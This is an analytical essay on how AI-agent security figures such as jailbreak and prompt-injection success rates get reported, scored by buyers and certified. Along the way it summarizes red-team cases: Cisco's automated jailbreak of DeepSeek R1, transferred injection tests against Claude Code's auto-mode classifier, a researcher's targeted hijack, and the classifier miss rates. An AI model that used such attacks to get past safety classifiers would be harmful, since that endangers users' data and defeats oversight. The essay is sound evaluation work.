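An earlier Cisco result reached a much wider audience. In January 2025, Cisco reported that an automated jailbreak method had succeeded against DeepSeek R1, an open model from a Chinese company, on all 50 prompts tested. Cisco's researchers had drawn the prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

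Fifty successes out of 50 is strong evidence about that method and that kind of prompt. The true success rate was probably at least 94%, by the same reasoning that sets an upper limit on a result of zero. But R1 was not much worse than some of the other models in the same test. The method succeeded on 96% of prompts against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two fewer prompts than against R1, and on 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, with the method succeeding on 26% of prompts.

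Many retellings kept the 100% and left out both the sample size and the other models. Wired's headline said the guardrails of DeepSeek's chatbot failed every test researchers tried. As the article explained, the researchers had run the model on their own machines and hadn't tested the chatbot. The test therefore didn't cover any protections DeepSeek had added to its app, or any filters that a company using R1 had added itself.

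Texas, Australia and New York State banned DeepSeek from government devices within about two weeks of Cisco's announcement. The reasons they gave publicly were the collection of users' data and the risk of foreign government access to it, and a jailbreak test measures neither. No public ban or purchasing decision appears to cite the 100% figure as its basis, despite the attention it received.

### Inside the scoring sheet

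How buyers use the figures to make decisions is the least publicly documented step, because vendors publish their claims but buyers usually keep their questionnaires, the answers and the scores private. VentureBeat wrote that procurement teams were starting to ask vendors for quantified data on agent security, but it didn't name any of the teams. Its comparison grid shows what a buyer could ask but not how anyone scored the replies. No public tender, marketplace listing or completed security questionnaire appears to request an attack success rate along with the attacker and the number of attempts, so an invented example has to stand in for a real one.

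Suppose a bank is choosing between Tern, the email agent from the earlier example, and a rival called Plover. The bank's scoring sheet weights security at 50%, features at 30% and price at 20%. Tern's vendor reports that the agent withstood an adaptive attacker in 80% of tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Plover's vendor reports a robustness score of 0.97 against known attacks, with one attempt at each. The bank's staff treat both figures as percentages and divide by ten, which gives Tern 8.0 and Plover 9.7.

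Plover wins, and the bank then pays Tern's testers to attack Plover under the conditions they had used for Tern. They succeed on 18 of the 40 tasks. Plover withstands the attacker in the other 55%, so its security score falls to 5.5.

| Criterion | Weight | Tern | Plover, vendor's figure | Plover, same test as Tern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 50% | 8.0 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Features | 30% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
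| Price | 20% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted total | | 7.80 | 8.35 | 6.25 |

Tern now leads by a wide margin. Plover would have kept its lead only if the attacker had succeeded on five tasks or fewer. Changing the weights wouldn't have fixed the original sheet, because giving security more weight would have extended Plover's lead.

Tern also lost points because its vendor published the less favorable of its two rates. In the same test, 99% of individual attempts failed. If the vendor had advertised that figure, Tern would have scored 9.9 for security and 8.75 overall, beating Plover.

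Dividing by ten also hides large differences in attack success near the top of the scale. GPT-6 Sol's 99.99% and 97.13% would become 10.0 and 9.7, although attacks succeeded hundreds of times as often in one test as in the other. A slightly lower price could outweigh that 0.3-point difference.

The bank also has to decide how to score a vendor that publishes no figure. According to VentureBeat, for example, Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate. Cisco's 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro is not a substitute, because it comes from conversations in which the user is the attacker.

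Suppose a third agent, Dunlin, has no published security figure and scores 8 for both features and price. If the bank leaves the security row blank and averages the rest, Dunlin gets 8.0 and finishes ahead of Tern, which lost points for disclosing a result. If the bank enters zero, Dunlin gets 4.0. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a missing rate as untested and factor it into their risk scoring, but doesn't suggest how many points to deduct. It also recommends that buyers run their own injection test and set a pass mark before any agent goes live, which would keep a low price from making up for a failed security test.

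## Commissioned tests, audits and certificates

Most buyers can't attack an AI agent themselves, so they look for evidence that somebody other than the vendor has tried. An outside tester makes a figure more believable, but buyers can't tell from the tester's name which attacks it used, how many attempts it made or which configuration it attacked. Anyone who repeats the figure can keep the words "independently tested" and leave out these details.

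### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on August 7, 2026, reports one such test. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Auto mode is also the feature behind the 0% browser result for Opus 5.

Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out private data. The attacks' developers had optimized them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models in the results, so every reported model faced attacks transferred from another model.

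The agents also browsed the web through a thin integration that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measure of the underlying model, not of all the protections a real installation might have.

The post gives the rates in this table, and the counts follow from them.

| Agent | Permission setting | Success rate | Successful attempts |
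|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, average for its latest models | No checks | 0.09% | Probably 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | No checks | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The 0.09% must come from more than 720 attempts, because a single success in 720 would be 0.14%. Two successes in 2,160 attempts, 720 on each of three models, would match the figure.

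The formula for clean results puts the 95% upper limit on each model's success rate at about 0.4% after zero successes in 720 attempts, if every attempt counts as a separate trial. The limit rises to 4.1% if only the scenarios count as separate trials.

The zero is very weak evidence of what auto mode adds. If auto mode did nothing and each attempt kept its 0.09% chance of success, a model would still have about an even chance of getting through 720 attempts without one succeeding. If only two attempts succeeded across the three models with the checks off, at least one model already had a perfect score.

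The same test is much more informative about OpenAI's product because many attacks succeeded without Auto-review, the equivalent feature in Codex. Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by 69%. Anthropic's July browser test is better evidence for auto mode because its attacks often worked on some of the unprotected models.

Anthropic's post has two other figures for what auto mode fails to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate study, researchers showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, missing 11%.

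A reader could take 0%, 7% or 11% from the same post as auto mode's failure rate. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks had to fool the model before the classifier had anything to block, and the model alone resisted nearly all of them. The other two tests gave the harmful action directly to the classifier. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points.

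### "Independent" and "commissioned"

Anthropic opens its section on prompt injection by saying that no attack in "an independent evaluation" by Trajectory Labs succeeded against any of its models, and says in a later paragraph that it commissioned the evaluation. A commissioned test can still be independent in an important way. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios, so Anthropic could not tune its models to them. But Anthropic still chose the tester and published the result in a product announcement.

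"Any of our models" is also broader than the test, which covered three models in auto mode and did not include the model the attackers had worked on.

"Third-party assessment" can refer to different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from assessments that apply independent methods. A company could truthfully advertise either as outside scrutiny, but an assessor who only checks the developer's tests might never attack the system.

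On October 22, Anthropic added a note to the post, announcing that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps and specifying that the post's data is for Claude Code only. Anthropic was right to add this condition, because the 0% would otherwise seem to cover every app with a feature of the same name. Someone who copied the figure in August would not have seen the note.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation. He quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a better title for the announcement. The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Seventy-two scenarios with transferred attacks can't support a claim that broad. Anthropic was more careful in its post,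 acknowledging that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

### Zero percent against 80%

In late August, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in three or four of five runs for each of three variants. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the feature was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience "backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

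Cyber Security News' *Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode Hijacked via Prompt Injection* begins with a success rate of 60% to 80%, then contrasts it with Anthropic's 0.00%. The article describes Rehberger's work as a limited lab test and gives the number of runs further down. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports Rehberger's claim that the attack "works 80% of the time" without giving the number of runs. The 80% rate is for the most successful variant. With five runs, each run changes the rate by 20 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for four successes is 28% to over 99%.

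The two figures are compatible. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked on models the attacks weren't designed for. Rehberger worked on the current product until an attack succeeded, then measured how reliably it succeeded again. For a buyer worried about a determined attacker, one working attack matters more than 720 failures of older ones, even though five runs can't show how likely another attacker is to find such a method or how long it would take.

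They may not even concern the same type of attack. Willison added an update three days later, after a reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Under the usual definition, the attack therefore wasn't prompt injection, and a perfect prompt injection test might have missed it.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* shows that a short account can keep both sets of conditions. Its summary gives the three results out of five and describes them as small samples. It also says the 0.00% came from a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

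### How an audit turns a result into a pass

Unlike a commissioned test, which produces a number, an audit normally ends in a verdict, such as a certificate, and many buyers see only the verdict. The auditor compares the evidence with a set of requirements, and any rates in that evidence stay in the auditor's files or in a report with limited circulation.

Suppose a certifier allows email agents an attack success rate of up to 5%. Attacks on Tern, the invented agent from earlier, succeeded in 1% of attempts but in 20% of its tasks. Tern passes if the certifier counts attempts and fails if the certifier counts tasks. If it passes, it gets the same certificate as an agent with a rate of 0.01% or 4.9%.

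A certificate's scope statement identifies the product or activities that the auditor examined. If Tern's certificate covers version 2.1 for reading email, a customer can't rely on it for a later version that also books travel. Auditors usually check only a sample of the evidence, such as some of the year's security incidents. They also examine a system at a particular time, but a certificate may last for years, and new models may come out in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 within four months in 2026.

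Some certificates cover an organisation rather than a product. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a company that carries out these audits, explains that the main visit checks whether the client has put its policies and procedures into practice. The client must also have completed at least one internal audit and one management review.

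An ISO 42001 certificate is valid for three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors return every year for a check that takes a third as long as the initial review, in which they read documents and meet the responsible staff. A companion standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements for the certifying bodies. It should make auditors more competent and consistent, but it doesn't make the audit a test of how systems withstand attacks.

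Tern's developer could in principle find that 30% of attacks succeed, record the risk, assign someone to deal with it and still pass a management audit. That would be reasonable, because the company noticed the problem and followed its procedure. The certificate becomes misleading only when a salesperson offers it as an answer to a question about prompt injection.

Certificates can also support other certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* advises auditors to examine existing ISO 42001 reports where applicable, along with SOC 2 reports, which cover a service provider's general controls. This avoids repeating work, but a buyer may need to find the earlier report to learn what its auditor examined.

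### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying resistance to attack. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against it, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) and says it usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent against threats including prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool use. Finally, the auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard.

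Schellman doesn't give a pass mark, a number of attempts or a description of the attacker. Sensiba, another auditor, says vendors fix the weaknesses found in testing before they receive the certificate. That makes the product safer, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how many weaknesses the testers found or whether they tested the fixes with new attacks. Apollo ran such a test on auto mode with attacks that Anthropic never saw, and the improved classifier caught only about half of the ones it had previously missed.

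In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers the report useful evidence but raises several concerns. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and audit firms want repeat business. AIUC has the largest conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the attack tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible.

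Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money on certified agents that cause damage. That is a serious argument, but it applies only to harms that the insurance covers and that customers notice and claim for.

Sales pages show little of this. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, promises "credible, independent evidence" that combines attack tests with an audit. AIUC-1 has a stricter schedule than ISO 42001. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

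AIUC itself recommends far more detail than a certificate can hold. In 2026 it answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* proposes that AI assurance records identify the configuration, the date and scope of testing, any unresolved findings and the changes that would require a new assessment. Those changes include a different model version, new instructions to the model, new permissions and new threats. The supporting evidence may include the test conditions, limitations and results.

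AIUC also argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a configured deployment is "appropriately controlled". By that reasoning, a bank couldn't rely on the Trajectory Labs result for its own installation of Claude Code, which would have different tools and access to different data.

Public audit reports that include an AI agent's attack results are hard to find. AIUC's recommendations describe what such a report could contain, but not how much of that information buyers currently receive.

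### Windows 2000 and the missing profile

Buyers of ordinary software had a similar problem more than 20 years ago. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, a product can receive an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly. The requirements they checked are in other documents. A *protection profile* sets requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems, and a *security target* sets out what one product claims to do.

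Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. The company "heavily touted" the certificate, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluators had used a profile from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that assumed a very mild attacker.

The NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) is for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from accidental or casual attempts to break security. The NSA says it isn't meant for determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. The NSA also assumes that administrators are careful and honest, and that any connected systems are under the same management and security policy, which rules out most of the internet. The profile lists no specific threats because the NSA derived its requirements from organisational policies.

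In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, translated these conditions into advice for ordinary users, such as not connecting the computer to the internet and not using email. He argued that EAL4 alone "tells you absolutely nothing useful", because it expresses confidence that a product meets an unknown set of requirements. In his example, a customer needs software that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints it red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to that customer.

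Shapiro proposed writing the result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the protection profile's initials before the assurance level. This adds only five characters and lets readers look up the assumed attacker. The label still omits the configuration, which was Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch.

Shapiro's other criticism was that EAL4 involved a lot of paperwork and almost no inspection of the code. Jarvis (2004) disputed this in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. The official method required evaluators to examine a subset of the code, test some security functions themselves and look for vulnerabilities. They could choose the size of the subset but were supposed to keep sampling until they were confident. Jarvis is right that this is more than an audit of paperwork. But evaluators only had to show that the product resisted attackers with "low attack potential",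 so a more thorough evaluation would not have made Windows 2000 suitable for a hostile network.

Jarvis blamed buyers, not the scheme, for comparing products by level alone, and advised them to read the security target. The two agree on the main point, that the level is meaningless without the requirements.

A later university course, METU's *Data Protection and Security*, reproduces much of Shapiro's text almost word for word without naming him. It includes his claim that evaluators inspect essentially none of the code but omits Jarvis's correction. It does quote the profile's description of the attacker, so its students learn the condition missing from Microsoft's headline result.

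Microsoft's *Overview* of the certification correctly describes a higher level as greater confidence that a product's security functions work properly. But the full title of a later Microsoft blog post, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, presents the certification as "a measure of how secure" the products are. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quoted a warning against this reading. An EAL4 product is more certain than an EAL2 product to perform as advertised, but it isn't necessarily more secure.

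Microsoft pointed out the missing conditions when they favoured its own product. Its paper *The importance of Evaluated Configuration* compares Windows Server 2003 with SuSE Linux, both of which had reached assurance level EAL4+, and complains that "subtlety is lost" when people decide by checklist. Evaluators had covered more of the server's uses for Windows than for SuSE, but a buyer who compared only the levels would have rated the two equal.

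The scheme's own vocabulary added to the problem. The NSA had described its profile as suitable for a "moderate level of risk". In a mailing-list discussion, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called such wording a form of "grade inflation" and attributed it to a fear that people would think security assurance was impossibly difficult. Adam Shostack, another participant, objected that businesses did consider EAL4 good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed, but replied that attackers routinely broke into these systems.

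### Scoring the attacker

The Common Criteria also has a method for stating how strong an attacker a product must resist. Evaluators add up points for what an attack requires. These are some of the point values in its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | No points | Intermediate value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to one day | Up to two months: 7 | Over six months: 19 |
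| Expertise | Layman | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard | Specialised: 4 | Several kinds of custom equipment: 9 |

A total of up to 9 points makes the required attack potential "Basic", 10 to 13 points "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate" and 20 to 24 "High". Under the Common Criteria (2022) definitions, an EAL4 product must resist an attacker with Enhanced-Basic potential.

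If an expert with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment needs two months to break a product, the attack scores 7 for time and 6 for expertise. The total is 13, so the product fails EAL4. If the attack takes three months, it scores 10 for time and 16 in total. The product can then pass even though the evaluators know about the weakness, because EAL4 doesn't cover attacks that difficult.

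This differs from an attack success rate because one successful attack within the claimed level is enough to fail the product. A system that stopped 719 out of 720 attacks would fail if the remaining one fell within that level. The score also depends on how hard the attack was to develop, which five successful runs or 720 failed ones don't show.

A rough calculation for Anthropic's 2025 public challenge shows how demanding this would be for AI. Someone found a universal jailbreak within a week, which scores 1 point for time. Even if the attack took experts in several fields, that would add only 8 points, for a total of 9, assuming that public information, free access and standard equipment were enough. A score of 9 is rated Basic, so the classifiers would have failed at every level. More elaborate attack software could raise the score, and the evaluators would first have to agree that a universal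 jailbreak defeated a protection claimed for the product.

The point values are based on judgment. The Common Criteria acknowledges that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that several weaknesses that are hard to exploit alone may together make a product easier to attack. Evaluators have kept the approach and adapted it. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives guidance for one type of hardware. A version for AI agents would need its own values for time and expertise, because attackers can now get much of both from another model.

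## Why conditions drop out when claims are repeated

People were repeating Microsoft's EAL4 grade without mentioning the kind of attacker it assumed two decades before anyone published an attack success rate for an AI agent. The people and the technology were different, so the cause is probably more general than careless reporting about AI. Organisation theorists, sociologists, health researchers and economists have all studied parts of the problem, mostly in other fields.

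### Passing on the conclusion

In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) use the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone in an organisation examines the evidence, draws a conclusion and passes on only that. The conclusion looks more certain than the evidence did. The next person can't check the reasoning without the evidence, and can only decide how far to trust the sender. Whoever handles the raw evidence first therefore has a lot of influence over everyone who works from the summary.

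In the earlier invented example, Tern's testers have a log of 2,000 attempts. They summarize it in a paragraph in their report, the vendor's sales team shortens the paragraph to "99% blocked", and a buyer enters 9.9 on a scoring sheet. A manager who doubts the 9.9 can check that 99% was converted correctly, but can't find out about the eight broken tasks from the score.

Conditions can drop out without anyone in this chain being dishonest. Passing on conclusions is how organisations divide their work, and few hospital managers could use all 244 pages of a system card. The idea also suggests that conditions are most at risk where a document passes from people who can judge the evidence to people who can't. It is less helpful with errors like AgentShield's, where a condition from one test ended up beside the result of another, and it is so broad that it fits almost any summary. The book's fame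 doesn't show that researchers have tested this part of it. Anderson and Lemken analysed how 1,400 management articles cite the book and found that half of the citations since 1990 concern cognitive limits and routines.

Memory seems to make the loss worse. In laboratory experiments, people who were paid to relay a forecast accurately by voice message lost more than twice as much information about its reliability as about the forecast itself. Their listeners then gave reliable and unreliable forecasts similar weight. Reliability was less likely to come to mind while the speakers were talking, though they hadn't decided it was unimportant.

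### From a reported result to a plain fact

Latour and Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979) traces the same kind of change in scientific writing. Latour spent two years observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. The book sorts scientists' statements into five types by how openly they show where a claim came from. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to Tern.

| Type | Form of the statement | Equivalent claim about Tern |
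|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture | Tern may turn out to resist most email attacks. |
| 2 | A claim with comments on the state of the evidence | There is some evidence that Tern resists email attacks, but only one team has tested it. |
| 3 | A claim with its source attached | Testers reported that Tern blocks 99% of email attacks. |
| 4 | The claim alone | Tern blocks 99% of email attacks. |
| 5 | Something too obvious to mention | (The buyer's questionnaire has no question about email attacks.) |

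Latour and Woolgar call the qualifications attached to a claim *modalities*. Scientists want their colleagues to drop them and use the claim as an established fact, preferably with a citation. One paper from the laboratory Latour and Woolgar studied reported that a synthetic substance suppressed growth hormone in rats as well as the natural substance did. Over the next few years, 53 papers cited it. Latour and Woolgar count 31 cases that borrowed the conclusion as a fact, while four papers confirmed it with new data and one raised doubts about a measurement.

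A conversation in the observer's notes shows how quickly a qualification can return. A scientist asked a colleague whether any clinical group had reported that tumour cells produce a certain hormone. The colleague had seen this "presented as a well-known fact" in some conference abstracts but, when asked about the evidence, wasn't sure that the researchers had tested for it directly.

Latour and Woolgar admit that grammar is an unreliable guide to how settled a claim is. A reference can weaken a claim by reminding readers that somebody made it, or strengthen it by showing that it has support. The words "independently tested" usually make a robustness figure more convincing, even when they replace a description of the test. Philosophers have also attacked their larger thesis that people construct facts, for example in *Latour's Prosaic Science*, but one can reject that thesis and still accept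 that qualifiers disappear.

The scheme only partly fits robustness figures, because a condition is different from a modality. If someone deletes "Anthropic reports that" from a sentence, the claim stays the same but is stated more confidently, which enough independent confirmation can justify. Deleting "with auto mode on" produces a different claim, which may be false even if the original was true. More tests with auto mode on can't justify that deletion, however many laboratories run them.

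### A belief that grew through citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how a single medical claim spread through citations. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched a large medical database for every English-language paper that addressed this belief and found 242 papers with 675 relevant citations between them.

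Four papers, all from one laboratory, had data that supported the claim, and six others had data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these ten papers. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres and the rest had five or fewer. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, and its members never cited one of them again.

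Some citations changed what the source had found. Three papers cited one study as confirmation, although it had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. An early paper suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later one, without new evidence, cited it to state as fact that they come before other damage. Of the 37 citations that supported claims about this timing, nine were to papers that didn't mention timing.

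Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg traced chains of citations and found that 95% of them passed through four reviews by the same research group. VentureBeat's article similarly helped spread the 31.5% browser figure, though on a much smaller scale.

Greenberg studied only one claim, and classifying citations requires judgment. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers. The analysis measures belief in the claim about beta amyloid, so it can't show that the claim is wrong. But researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the surgery works received only two citations, while supporters of the surgery cited one another heavily.

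*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* is closer to this subject because it concerns numbers. It maps citations for one set of statistics about food, across 764 documents, and another about water, across 2,926, to find chains that end in a document that either gives no source for the statistic or doesn't contain it.

A robustness figure usually does come from a real measurement. Its problem is more like that of the study with five patients, which doesn't support what people cite it for.

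### Exaggeration in press releases

Greenberg's papers were written by scientists for other scientists. The best evidence on how claims pass from researchers to the public comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. It compared each release with the original journal article and the resulting news stories, of which there were 668, to look for three kinds of exaggeration.

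| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the press release exaggerated | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from studies of animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last row is the nearest equivalent to a robustness figure quoted without its test set. A result in mice is reported as a result in people, much as a result from 129 browser environments is reported as a result for "the web". In this sample, the change had usually happened before a journalist wrote anything. Sumner and colleagues don't blame press officers alone, since scientists normally help draft and approve these press releases.

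Press releases that exaggerated were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Newspapers and websites covered 50% of the releases that overstated what animal research showed about humans and 43% of those that didn't. The gap was also seven points for the other two kinds of exaggeration, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant. However, the margins of error are wide enough to allow an increase in coverage of more than 20 points.

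The study is correlational, so a press officer and a journalist could have made the same mistake independently if the journal article was easy to misread. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with material from 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases overstating a correlation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the original study had received wide publicity. The drop may have had other causes, and the corresponding drop in news stories was not significant.

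### A trial of caveats

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the link with an experiment. They randomly assigned 312 draft health press releases from nine British press offices to four groups. For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For another, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

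In the groups with a suggested sentence about cause and effect, 15% of the news stories included such a statement, compared with 10% in the other groups, but the difference wasn't significant. Press offices had weakened the comparison by rejecting many of the suggestions and starting to write their own caveats. About 40% of the press releases in the groups with the suggestion included a statement, compared with 17% of the others.

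Adams and colleagues therefore also compared press releases by what they contained. When the press release had such a statement, only 20% of the news stories included it. When it didn't, journalists rarely added one themselves, and fewer than 1% of stories had it. This comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the press releases could explain part of the gap.

Many scientists and press officers fear that caveats reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 53% of the press releases in the groups with suggested caveats made the news, compared with 56% of the others. The difference wasn't significant, but the margin of error includes a fall to about 50%. Of the press releases that actually contained a caveat, 66% made the news, compared with 52% of those without one. That may only be because press offices took more care over studies they expected to be popular.

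*How journalists deal with scientific uncertainty* (2018) gives some support to the fear. It reports that mentioning uncertainty usually made a story less newsworthy, although sometimes the uncertainty was what made it newsworthy. Journalists may also skip a story if acknowledging doubts about its main claim would ruin it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trial. A story can still be worth running if it explains that a study was observational, but a story saying that someone "may have solved prompt injection" might not be if it adds that the attackers had targeted an older model.

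### How far the health findings apply

Some of the cases traced earlier fit the health research well, because Anthropic's blog post or system card had left out a condition that later writers missed. In others, such as the 31.5% browser figure, the source included the conditions, but they disappeared later.

The percentages from the health studies probably don't apply to robustness figures. The health trial covered general news outlets, while many readers get robustness figures from trade publications that write for specialists. VentureBeat kept most of the conditions of the browser test, so a survival rate of 20% may be too pessimistic for the trade press. On the other hand, a health caveat takes one sentence, while a robustness figure has many more conditions to keep. A robustness figure may also be repeated in a vendor's slides and a buyer's scoring sheet, whereas the health studies tracked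 claims only as far as the news story.

Expertise may not do much to prevent this either. The researchers whose papers Greenberg studied were writing about their own field and could have read the original papers. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for robustness figures, so the evidence that they lose their conditions comes from individual cases.

### Why good results don't force full disclosure

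Vendors know their own test conditions and want to sell, so one might expect at least the good ones to publish everything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose four vendors run the same test and get attack success rates of 2%, 10%, 20% and 40%. They can't lie about the results, but they can withhold them.

If none of the four vendors publishes its result, buyers assume the average, which is 18%. The vendors with 2% and 10% can improve on that by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 30% from the two silent vendors, so the one with 20% publishes as well. That leaves only the vendor with 40%, and buyers can now infer its result from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

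The prediction fits Anthropic, which published a 90.93% success rate against its own model, but not Google, which published no rate for Gemini 3. The argument depends on assumptions that often fail in this market.

Buyers can infer a bad result from a vendor's silence only if they know the vendor has a result. A small company may never have paid for a test. Suppose nine in ten silent vendors have never tested their agents, which have an average failure rate of 18%, and the tenth is hiding a rate of 40%. The average for a silent vendor is then about 20%, so the vendor hiding 40% is fairly safe from suspicion. A vendor with a true rate of 20% also gains almost nothing by publishing it. Some vendors may even prefer not to run the test, since they can't be accused of hiding a result they don't have.

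The example also assumes that all four vendors ran the same test. In practice, each vendor chooses its own attacker, number of attempts and unit, and can then publish a true number that suits it. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which one to show.

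Buyers can allow for missing conditions only if they know which conditions matter. In theory, a sceptical buyer can assume the worst that is consistent with what the vendor has disclosed, and read a bare "1%" as the rate for one attempt by a weak attacker with every safeguard on. But a buyer who has never heard of a per-scenario rate won't notice that the number of attempts is missing, and will take the 1% at face value.

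Tern's vendor shows what this does to the incentive. It can advertise only its 1% per-attempt rate, or also disclose that attackers broke 20% of the tasks. Suppose sceptical buyers treat an unexplained 1% as 30%, while trusting buyers believe it. If a fraction *s* of buyers are sceptical, the average buyer will think the rate is:

30*s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 1 + 29*s* percent

Full disclosure gives 20% for everyone, so it helps the vendor only if 1 + 29*s* is more than 20, which requires about 66% of buyers to be sceptical. Below that level, a vendor that discloses looks worse than it would have with the bare number, and worse than any rival that published one. The 30% is a guess, and a vendor with a weaker product would need even more sceptical buyers for disclosure to help.

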